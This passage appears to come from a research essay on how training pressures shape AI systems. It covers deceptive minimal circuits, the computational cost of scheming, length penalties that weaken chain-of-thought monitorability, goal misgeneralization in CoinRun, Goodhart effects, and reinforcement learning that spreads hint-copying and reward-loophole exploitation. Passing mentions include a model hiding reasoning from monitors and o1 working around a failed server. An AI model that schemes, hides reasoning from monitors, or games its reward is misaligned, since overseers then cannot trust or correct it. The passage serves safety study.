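Optimization favors the solver as long as the time penalty p is below about 0.026. If the system has to handle ten such mazes, storing all the paths takes 100,000 bits, and optimization favors the solver until p reaches about 0.34. Time pressure can therefore exclude search, but the penalty needed to do so rises with the variety of the task.

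### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Researchers have studied an idealized version of speed pressure using Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A program can describe a loop once and run it 1,000 times, but a circuit needs 1,000 copies of the gates. Minimizing a circuit's size therefore penalizes long computations, even those a short program could describe. Hubinger and colleagues offered the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer.

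The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Open question*, in which he imagined selecting an algorithm because it had predicted well in the past. The algorithm might be a "daemon", a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own ends. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem could not be a daemon, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop predicting well.

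He could not prove this intuition. Nobody had precisely defined a daemon, and a daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled throughout the circuit that no efficient method could remove it. A proof therefore could not rely on an efficient method for shrinking any circuit that contains a daemon.

Wei Dai pointed out another gap in Christiano's argument. A small circuit may save computation by pursuing something simpler than its task, just as a child feels pain instead of calculating its chances of having descendants. The circuit would keep pursuing this in environments where it no longer helped. Christiano agreed that his argument covered only systems that perform the task as a means to some further end, not systems that pursue a useful stand-in for it. He thought stand-ins were much more likely but easier to deal with, since developers could test the system in a wider range of situations.

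Some tasks also require a goal-directed reasoner. For example, the smallest circuit that predicts a chess player's moves may have to reproduce the player's planning. Christiano accepted that any theorem would have to exclude such tasks.

### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger replied in 2019, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that even the smallest circuit may be unsafe if it has to learn while it runs. He starts with a set of tasks, such as classifying an image using labeled examples. He assumes that the smallest circuit with a given average performance on the set searches for a good model for each task and then runs it. He also assumes that for at least one task, this search finds a model that behaves deceptively.

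Hubinger then merges the tasks into one. Each episode starts in a random state from one of the original tasks and follows that task's rules and rewards. A circuit's expected reward on the merged task equals its average reward on the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches the required level is the same one as before. This circuit finds and runs the deceptive model whenever an episode starts in the bad task, so the merged task is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

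Christiano's shortcut fails here because the size penalty applies to the whole circuit, including the part that searches for models. The search that uses the least computation may therefore find a model that uses more computation than necessary. If a quick search tends to find short programs, and the shortest programs for a hard task are optimizers with unintended goals, then selecting the whole system for speed still carries the danger of favoring short programs.

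Hubinger says the smallest circuit would probably store all the answers for a small set of tasks. But storing answers takes more resources as their number grows, as with the sums in the grokking experiments, so a general learning procedure eventually needs fewer.

One commenter observed that the proof does not rely on any particular property of deception or search. It shows only that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose minimal circuit also has that property. The case that minimal circuits can be deceptive therefore depends on the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said the story about search was meant to make the assumptions plausible.

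Another commenter doubted that the smallest or fastest system would learn at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. The pressure that removes needless deception should therefore also remove the search and keep only its result. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He thought that with enough different functions, it would be hard to do better than gradient descent, which is itself a search. The commenter agreed that a table of answers wouldn't work, but still expected very good heuristics to beat a learning procedure.

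The commenter's objection seems right for an AI service that handles a few kinds of input, since developers can train the answers into it beforehand. Hubinger's first assumption is much more realistic for language models, which have to pick up new patterns from their prompts. His other assumption, that the inner search finds something deceptive, is still unproven in both cases.

A later commenter on the 2018 post, apparently Christiano himself, called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to the question. The commenter also suggested that if developers found a safe and competitive way to search by penalizing computation, they could reward a system for using the same method in its own internal searches, but left open whether this would work.

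### What hidden reasoning would cost

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computation hidden reasoning takes. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Unlike a model that just pursues reward, a schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. It may also sabotage its work in the meantime, which takes more reasoning because it has to avoid getting caught.

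Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to perform well takes ten of those steps, the schemer spends about 0.1% of its computation on something other than the task. The schemer may have a simpler goal, because almost any goal can motivate scheming. But a capable model already represents concepts such as honesty, so using one of them in its goal should take few extra parameters. Carlsmith assumes a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%.

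The percentage of extra computation the schemer uses is a thousand times the percentage of parameters it saves. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The two percentages measure different resources, and training may be more sensitive to one than to the other.

He also gives reasons why the extra reasoning may add little time. A model might do it in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning for each input. It could also avoid sabotage and wait for an opportunity so obvious that checking for it takes little effort. Remembering the conclusion has a possible drawback for the schemer, since gradient descent might produce Christiano's shortcut by keeping the remembered rule to perform well and removing the goal that led to it.

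Even if internal search makes a model slower, speed pressure suppresses it only if training is sensitive to the difference. Carlsmith calls training's tolerance for such inefficiencies "slack". He thinks larger influences, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or when developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1%. Drexler's argument assumes strong optimization, which leaves little slack, so it is more persuasive for heavily optimized services than for models in general.

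Developers could deliberately increase the time pressure, for example by limiting a model's compute. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a 2022 argument by Hubinger, states that models trained this way would not be competitive. Carlsmith agrees that such measures can come close to using less capable models. But he notes that even modest time pressure might be enough if speed already counts against schemers more than simplicity favors them.

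### Turning a slow procedure into fast weights

A system can also respond to time pressure by keeping the results of a slow procedure and dropping the procedure. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use "internalization" to mean a change in a network's weights that lets it carry out a procedure in far fewer steps.

Researchers tested this with small transformers that had to track a counter and give its final state after up to 25 inputs. On a counter that returns to 0 after 6, for example, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 move it from 0 to 3, then to 1, then back to 0. Networks trained only on the inputs and the final answer failed, while those that learned to write out every intermediate state succeeded. The researchers then took networks trained on the intermediate states and gradually removed those states from the training examples. Many of these networks learned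 to give the right answer immediately.

Some of the successful networks had only a single layer, and extra width helped more than extra depth, so they were not simply performing one written step in each layer. But internalizing the steps made networks less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers changed how they sampled the input numbers, networks that wrote out the steps still did well, while the faster ones succeeded far less often. The faster networks had apparently learned shortcuts suited to their training distribution. This partly supports Drexler, since removing the slow procedure made the system narrower.

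A time penalty that prevents slow intermediate steps from the start could also stop a system from ever learning a fast method, because the system may need to learn the slow steps first. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden group of bits by first learning the intermediate steps and then dropping them. Learning the same function directly from the answers is computationally hard.

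AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trains a neural network in repeated rounds. In each round, a tree search uses the network to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and training adjusts the network to predict those moves directly. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The network can suggest a good move without searching, but its suggestions still reflect earlier searches for ways to win.

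By the same reasoning, a system could keep habits it acquired while searching for ways to achieve an unintended objective, even after a time penalty removed the search. It would probably be worse at pursuing that objective when circumstances changed, which would make it safer. But the absence of search would not show that its habits served the intended objective.

A network can also keep both the fast and the slow method. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single network on a mixture of answers with different numbers of written steps, and it could then either answer immediately or write out all the steps. It was more accurate on unfamiliar inputs when it wrote out the steps.

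### Reasoning models are rewarded for thinking longer

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that a system's implicit time penalty gets weaker if the system can save intermediate results and return to them. Reasoning models do this by writing out their work on a problem, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each forward pass takes a limited amount of computation, but the model can use thousands of passes for one answer.

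*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning usually makes chains of thought longer. *Re²* (2026) attributes the growth in its experiments to more self-reflection, error correction and switching between strategies. Wrong chains of thought were noticeably longer than correct ones, because models often tried to repair a bad start. This trial and error looks a lot like search, but it does not show that the model scores its options by a fixed internal objective.

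*Ring-Zero* (2026) shows how much the extra time can improve accuracy. It describes a trillion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers and the required format, with no direct penalty for length. In the last stage of training, the model learned to work with three budgets. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Budget | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
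|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

Going from the low to the medium budget adds more than 20 percentage points on both sets. Going from medium to high more than doubles the number of tokens but adds only 0.6 points on one set and 4.3 on the other. A moderate penalty on tokens would therefore remove much of the longest reasoning but leave a strong incentive to reason.

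Some of the growth in response length has little to do with better reasoning. In the *Ring-Zero* experiments, responses kept getting longer even on easy questions the model already answered correctly. The paper attributes this "length inertia" to a training loss that counts every token equally and so favors long responses. Averaging the loss over each response kept the length flat. Doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but increased reward only marginally.

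The cost of running models, by contrast, favors shorter reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek designed *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) largely to reduce that cost. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion for each token it writes, and DeepSeek controls its reasoning effort partly through a penalty on tokens. But efficient design also makes long reasoning cheaper. When the model's working text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter. Savings on each step can lead people to pay for more steps, as in the rebound in use that Drexler described.

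### What length penalties change

Developers often add a term to the reward that favors shorter responses, but a crude penalty can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that penalizing a one-billion-parameter Llama model for every token cut its average response to school mathematics problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%.

Other models have lost much less accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares several versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. On one test, the version with the shortest responses used 3,272 tokens instead of the original's 13,213, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5%. On an easier test, it used less than half as many tokens as the original and was slightly more accurate. Much of the longer output was evidently unnecessary. Some of the shortening may have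 another cause, since *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that training with limited space can also make responses shorter.

The effect of a length penalty on accuracy depends on which reasoning it removes. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on hard competition problems. A more selective penalty matched the average accuracy of one spread evenly across the steps, using 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model answered correctly in more than a quarter but at most three quarters of its attempts. Speed pressure therefore affects accuracy most on questions that a model answers inconsistently.

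Many penalties leave slack for hidden reasoning. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) receives a certain number of tokens free, and only successful runs that exceed this number lose reward for length. An agent that stayed within the allowance could spend 50 tokens on an unrelated aim at no cost. A method that compares responses to the same problem is stricter. For a correct response of n tokens, the reward is

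1 + β × [0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the responses range from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and β is 0.1, an extra 50 tokens reduce the reward by only 0.0025. A hidden aim that raised the chance of a correct answer by about a quarter of a percentage point would make up for that.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how three methods affected three models: this comparative penalty, cutting off responses at a fixed length, and giving the model a target length in its prompt. They trained the models only on competition mathematics but also tested them on other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient had diabetes.

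They measured how much a chain of thought helped other models predict what its author would answer in a similar case:

(accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the chain raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 76%, the score is 16/40, or 40%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model answered yes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic range and about a quarter of samples for normal glucose. In its chains of thought, it still named glucose as the main factor. The pressure had shortened the model's explanations and changed its decisions on a task it wasn't training on.

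The damage was not inevitable. Under the comparative penalty, one model's chains of thought became 65% shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading suggestions to medical questions, such as a sentence saying that doctors usually choose a particular wrong answer. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, a monitor that read only the chain of thought judged that one model had ignored the suggestion in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the shortest target length. Moderate shortening did much less harm, and even very short chains usually revealed when a user's own views had influenced an answer.

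A penalty on written tokens doesn't directly discourage search within a single forward pass, because each pass uses a fixed amount of compute. A model can therefore keep some of its accuracy by doing more useful work per token, as the counter networks did when their written steps disappeared. *Selective Latent Thinking* proposes doing this deliberately by replacing parts of the written reasoning with a compressed internal form. Such methods could reduce the amount of search people can read by more than they reduce the amount the model performs.

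## How much of a system's behavior the training objective fixes

Penalties on size and speed influence which system training produces, but the task score has most of the influence. In Section 8.3 of the 2019 report, Drexler writes that full optimization typically yields a unique maximum value and also "robust constraints on the system itself". Optimization constrains only the features that affect the score, so many different systems can reach that maximum. For example, a car built purely for speed has to be low and light, but it can be any color.

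### Millions of perfect scores

Suppose a service receives 10 bits and answers yes or no. It has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, and each can have either answer, so there are 2^1,024 possible functions. Training data with the correct answers for 1,000 inputs exclude nearly all of them. The remaining functions agree on those 1,000 inputs but can answer the other 24 in any combination, so 2^24, or about 16.8 million, functions get a perfect score on the training data.

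By Yudkowsky's measure, this training has supplied 1,000 bits of optimization, the most its score allows. A million more passes through the same data would not exclude any more functions, because all 16.8 million that remain already make no errors on that data. Each new example would exclude half of the remaining functions, so only the full set of 1,024 examples would leave exactly one.

When several functions satisfy the training objective equally well, as with the whole-number functions of Ebtekar and colleagues, preferences built into the learning algorithm, called inductive biases, determine which one it learns. These biases come from such things as the network's design, the update rule and the starting values of the parameters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) describes how starting values can favor some functions over others, though the rest of training may erase this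 effect.

Drexler's objective also counts costs, which can break the tie between functions with equal scores, but the function with the lowest cost may not be the intended one. Suppose the intended rule is "yes if the first bit is 1, but always no if the last six bits are all 1s". Sixteen inputs end in six 1s, and suppose all of them are among the 24 missing from training. The shorter rule "yes if the first bit is 1" then also gets a perfect score. A penalty on size selects this shorter rule, even though it gives the wrong answer on the eight inputs that start with 1 and end in six 1s.

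### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that underspecification is common in practice. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the model's starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs but differed much more on artificially distorted ones. Models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs also varied more when the pictures came from a camera type missing from the training data. Good results on held-out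 data therefore support predictions only about data from the same source.

The random seed may affect the behavior of larger models less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged, and some later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if training fixes behavior only where the data provide good coverage.

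Variation can return when developers train a finished model further. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained copies of the same model on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. The extra training made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

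### The agent that ran right

A classifier that fails on a distorted photograph has usually made a mistake. An agent can also keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The maze with red doors was a thought experiment about this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations.

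The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. Because the game generates levels automatically, the agent had to learn to handle unfamiliar obstacles, and it did. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

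In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that chose randomly among moves to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

As with the red doors, more training on the original levels would not have favored the intended goal, but training on different levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents ignored it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere.

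The agent's actual target was hard to identify. Its training algorithm used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Training on one correct reward had therefore led the actor to move right and the critic to assign high values to positions near the wall.

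These results show that a correct and bounded score can leave an agent with an unintended aim. The agent need not have been a learned optimizer, since reflexes for running to the right would produce the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues also make this distinction.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it preferred matching color to matching shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and arrived at a different explanation. Such agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by relying on either channel. When offered a yellow gem and a green line,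 many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in their random seed. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly see a green line, which explains much but not all of the variation. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers who trained and tested a single agent would be very unlikely to learn that this could happen.

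### Why the simpler aim can win

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a mathematical explanation of when agents settle for a simple aim. They study an idealized learner that, roughly speaking, favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

The learner favors the policy with the lowest total of n × regret + λ ln n, where n is the number of episodes, regret is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ measures the policy's complexity. Suppose running right has a λ of 10 and seeking the coin has a λ of 50. If some training levels place the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, running right might have a regret of 0.1 and seeking the coin a regret of zero. After 1,000 episodes, the totals are 169 for running right and 345 for seeking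 the coin, so the learner runs right. After 10,000 episodes, they are 1,092 and 461, so the learner seeks the coin.

If the coin is always at the end, both policies have zero regret. Their totals after 10,000 episodes are then 92 and 461, and running right stays ahead however long training continues.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the corner and pass through the cheese if convenient, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Strong optimization corrected its aim because the data distinguished the cheese from the corner. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), by largely the same researchers, found that the network kept getting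 simpler internally after its behavior had practically stopped changing. Optimization was still constraining the system, as Drexler would expect, but this no longer affected what it did.

### Aims left over from earlier training

Developers usually train current AI systems in several stages, and an earlier stage can determine behavior that a later one leaves open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments, including objects with colors and shapes it had never seen.

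Nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects, but the agents mostly made them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent is expected to choose A 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of pairs the researchers had not used to calculate the scores. The behavior that training does not fix can therefore be quite orderly.

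The agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which training raises the value of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that trains on red crosses ends up valuing red and crosses at 2 each. When it then trains on red rings, red already contributes 2 points, so training adds 1 each to red and rings. The agent now values a red ring at 4 but a red cross at 5, and it would choose the cross 73% of the time. An agent that had trained only on red rings would choose the cross 12% of the time, although both agents would go to the ring in every maze of their final training.

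The real model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and it predicted the agents' choices better than several alternatives. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, usually with a single seed for each sequence of goals.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar effect in language models. They invented a job in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that never mentions cost. A second copy read about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always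 favored the same crew. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

This is the ten-bit problem in a large language model. The final training data gave both copies the same answers, and the text they had trained on earlier determined how they acted elsewhere. But this influence was easy to disrupt. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favored the opposite motive, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. As in CoinRun, a few examples that separated two aims had a large effect.

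Examples of some rules did not reliably teach a model the other rules. In another test, the final training clearly favored the charter but included examples of only five of its seven clauses. The model that had read about the charter followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an artificial setting.

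*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can lead to goal misgeneralization. How often misgeneralization occurs depends on the data and the algorithm's biases.

### Faulty objectives and Goodhart's law

In CoinRun, the developers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted, but it ran past the coin in the new levels. Training can also go wrong because the objective itself is faulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people they were right, but no better at being right. Researchers can use the training reward to tell the two problems apart, because it is low when the agent runs past the coin and high when a system fools its judges.

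A faulty objective can become more harmful as optimization gets stronger. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose developers test many translation systems and release the one an automatic grader scores highest. For nearly all candidates, the score equals the true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. But each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing worthless text that the grader mistakenly scores 20.

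| Candidates tried | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Trying more candidates keeps raising the winner's score, but its quality falls sharply. If the grader were never wrong by more than one point, the winner's quality would always be within a point of its score, and trying more candidates would do little harm. The harm therefore depends on how large the grader's rare errors are compared with real differences in quality.

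Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build on mathematical results of this kind and describe three cases. In the benign case, very good systems are more common than very large errors in the measure, and further optimization remains useful. In the weak case, further optimization eventually stops helping. In the strong case, it makes the system worse by the standard the developers care about. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies or where the breaking point lies, because that would require a formal description of what people want. They consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

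They also argue that a trained system would not fully satisfy even a perfect objective. A limited network can't represent every function, a finite sample differs from the world, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. Stronger optimization mainly reduces the last of these errors. The finite sample is most relevant to CoinRun because it changes what the system learns to do.

Their warning about faulty measures is sound, but their argument for a general limit is weaker. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that the errors in real training objectives belong to the strong case. Their prediction that continued optimization will lead to a loss of human control also depends on the system seeking resources and resisting correction, which Drexler disputes for bounded tasks. Stopping early can even preserve a wrong aim.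 Midway through training, the mouse in Elliott and colleagues' grid headed for the corner, and it went straight to the cheese only later.

Drexler would welcome a limit on capacity. But in 2019 he also recommended optimizing strongly for an objective that penalizes side effects, and Goodhart's law applies to the measure of side effects too. A delivery robot penalized for the damage its cameras record could improve its score by doing damage where the cameras can't see it.

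### Using a service only on familiar inputs

The service model suggests that a service's behavior on unfamiliar inputs matters much less if developers use it only on inputs like those in training and check what it delivers. In the ten-bit example, suppose all 1,024 inputs are equally common in use. Out of a million requests, about 23,400 will use one of the 24 inputs whose answers training did not settle. A function picked at random from those with perfect scores would get about half of these requests wrong. If a check catches nine out of ten errors, about 1,170 wrong answers reach clients. Developers can prevent all of these errors by blocking the 24 unfamiliar inputs.

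Testing can support this reply without revealing how the service works inside. If a service handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without an error, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. This holds even if the service is a learned optimizer with an odd aim, provided that later requests come from the same source and the service doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. But at a failure rate just under one in 1,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail almost 1,000 times daily.

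Unfamiliar inputs are easy to block when there are only 1,024, but much harder to block when they are images or text. A CoinRun level with the coin in a new place looks almost exactly like a training level, so a filter that compares pictures would probably let it through. Moving the coin changes its connection to the end of the level, which developers could have varied in training if they had thought of it.

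How often a service receives unfamiliar inputs depends largely on who controls the inputs. Engineers who run a single factory machine can keep its parts and lighting much the same for years. A hospital may buy a new camera, as in the retinal example, and a public language model receives whatever people type. Unfamiliar inputs also affected chess networks, which made many more illegal moves when games began from random positions.

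Successful services can also change their own inputs. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change its users' behavior, so that its training data no longer describe those users. They expect such effects to grow as AI systems become more widely used. A translation service influences its inputs less, though writers may start to simplify their sentences to suit it.

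Checks work best when errors are easy to recognize and there is time to correct them. A bilingual editor can reject a bad translation before anyone relies on it, but a check on a payment may come too late if the service has already sent it. Asking a system about its aims can also be misleading. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that had come to choose profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed the charter. The difference was immediately clear in cases where the charter and profit favored different crews.

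To write such test cases, developers have to guess which aims a system might have learned. Brown and Young's model could eventually help with this. After they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two, though so far only for colored shapes in mazes.

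## What stronger reinforcement learning has done to models

The agent that ran past the coin was a small network trained on a single game. Developers now optimize language models much harder, and these models already have broad abilities from pretraining. Much of this optimization is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. Each problem is a bounded task with a simple score, so the results are evidence about what strong optimization for bounded tasks does to a system that is already general.

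### Training on answers that a program can check

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The overview *What is Reinforcement Learning?* credits DeepSeek's R1 model with popularizing GRPO and establishing an approach in which reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes the right answers more likely, including any steps that contributed nothing. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

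The training distribution for this method can be very narrow. According to the same overview, training on a single example raised a model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. A model can't learn the methods for hundreds of problems from one, so the training must mostly have drawn out abilities it already had. In another project, TTRL, researchers had no answer key and rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, yet its score on a mathematics competition still improved by more than 200%.

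Measurements of the parameters also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly redirects mechanisms the model already has. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, training produces a table of a million changes to the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that replacing this table with the product of one column and one row, here only 2,000 numbers, recovers over 99% of the gains in reasoning. The research summary *the path not taken* reports that reinforcement learning also appears to change few parameters and makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

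Reinforcement learning therefore removes little of the unrelated ability that Drexler expected it to remove. A model trained this way only on mathematics keeps most of its knowledge of law or cooking, because the updates barely change it. The critics' view also needs adjusting, because pretraining appears to have built most of the general abilities before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can still spread habits to new kinds of task. After training on general puzzles, for example, o1 worked around a failed server in a hacking exercise.

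The training does erode the readability of a model's reasoning. The checking program looks only at the final answer, so two chains of thought that reach the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is gibberish. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that optimizing for checkable answers allows a model's language to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, drift arose specifically when models had to learn reasoning that training could not draw out of the original model. Koller also proves that developers can't constrain the drift without constraining the expected reward. This is an example of Drexler's mechanism affecting a trait people wanted to keep, since readability contributes nothing to the score and optimization therefore creates no pressure to preserve it.

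### Habits that spread along with right answers

Because GRPO strengthens whole answers, it can also strengthen habits that merely tend to occur in the right ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. For a trait that one can recognize from the answer itself, the change in how common it is after one update is

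change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 48%, and the covariance is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. The equation applies even if the reward isn't defined in terms of hints. If no answer has the trait at the start, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

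Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. In each run, they trained it on 1,600 multiple-choice arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then gave the trained models 512 questions where every suggestion was wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones.

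The scoring in this experiment was correct and the task was very narrow, yet training produced an unwanted habit of copying suggestions. A model that guesses among four options scores 0.25 per question on average, while one that copies a suggestion that is right half the time scores 0.5. Doing the arithmetic would score 1, but the models learned to copy because that strategy was easy to find. Longer training might have corrected this, though a strategy that is already common gets more practice and may remain the most common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

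The same thing can happen with loopholes in the score. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), researchers trained language models in four environments with deliberate weaknesses, including a flawed measure of success and a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the weaknesses without being told to.

### Hacking a reward and seeking it

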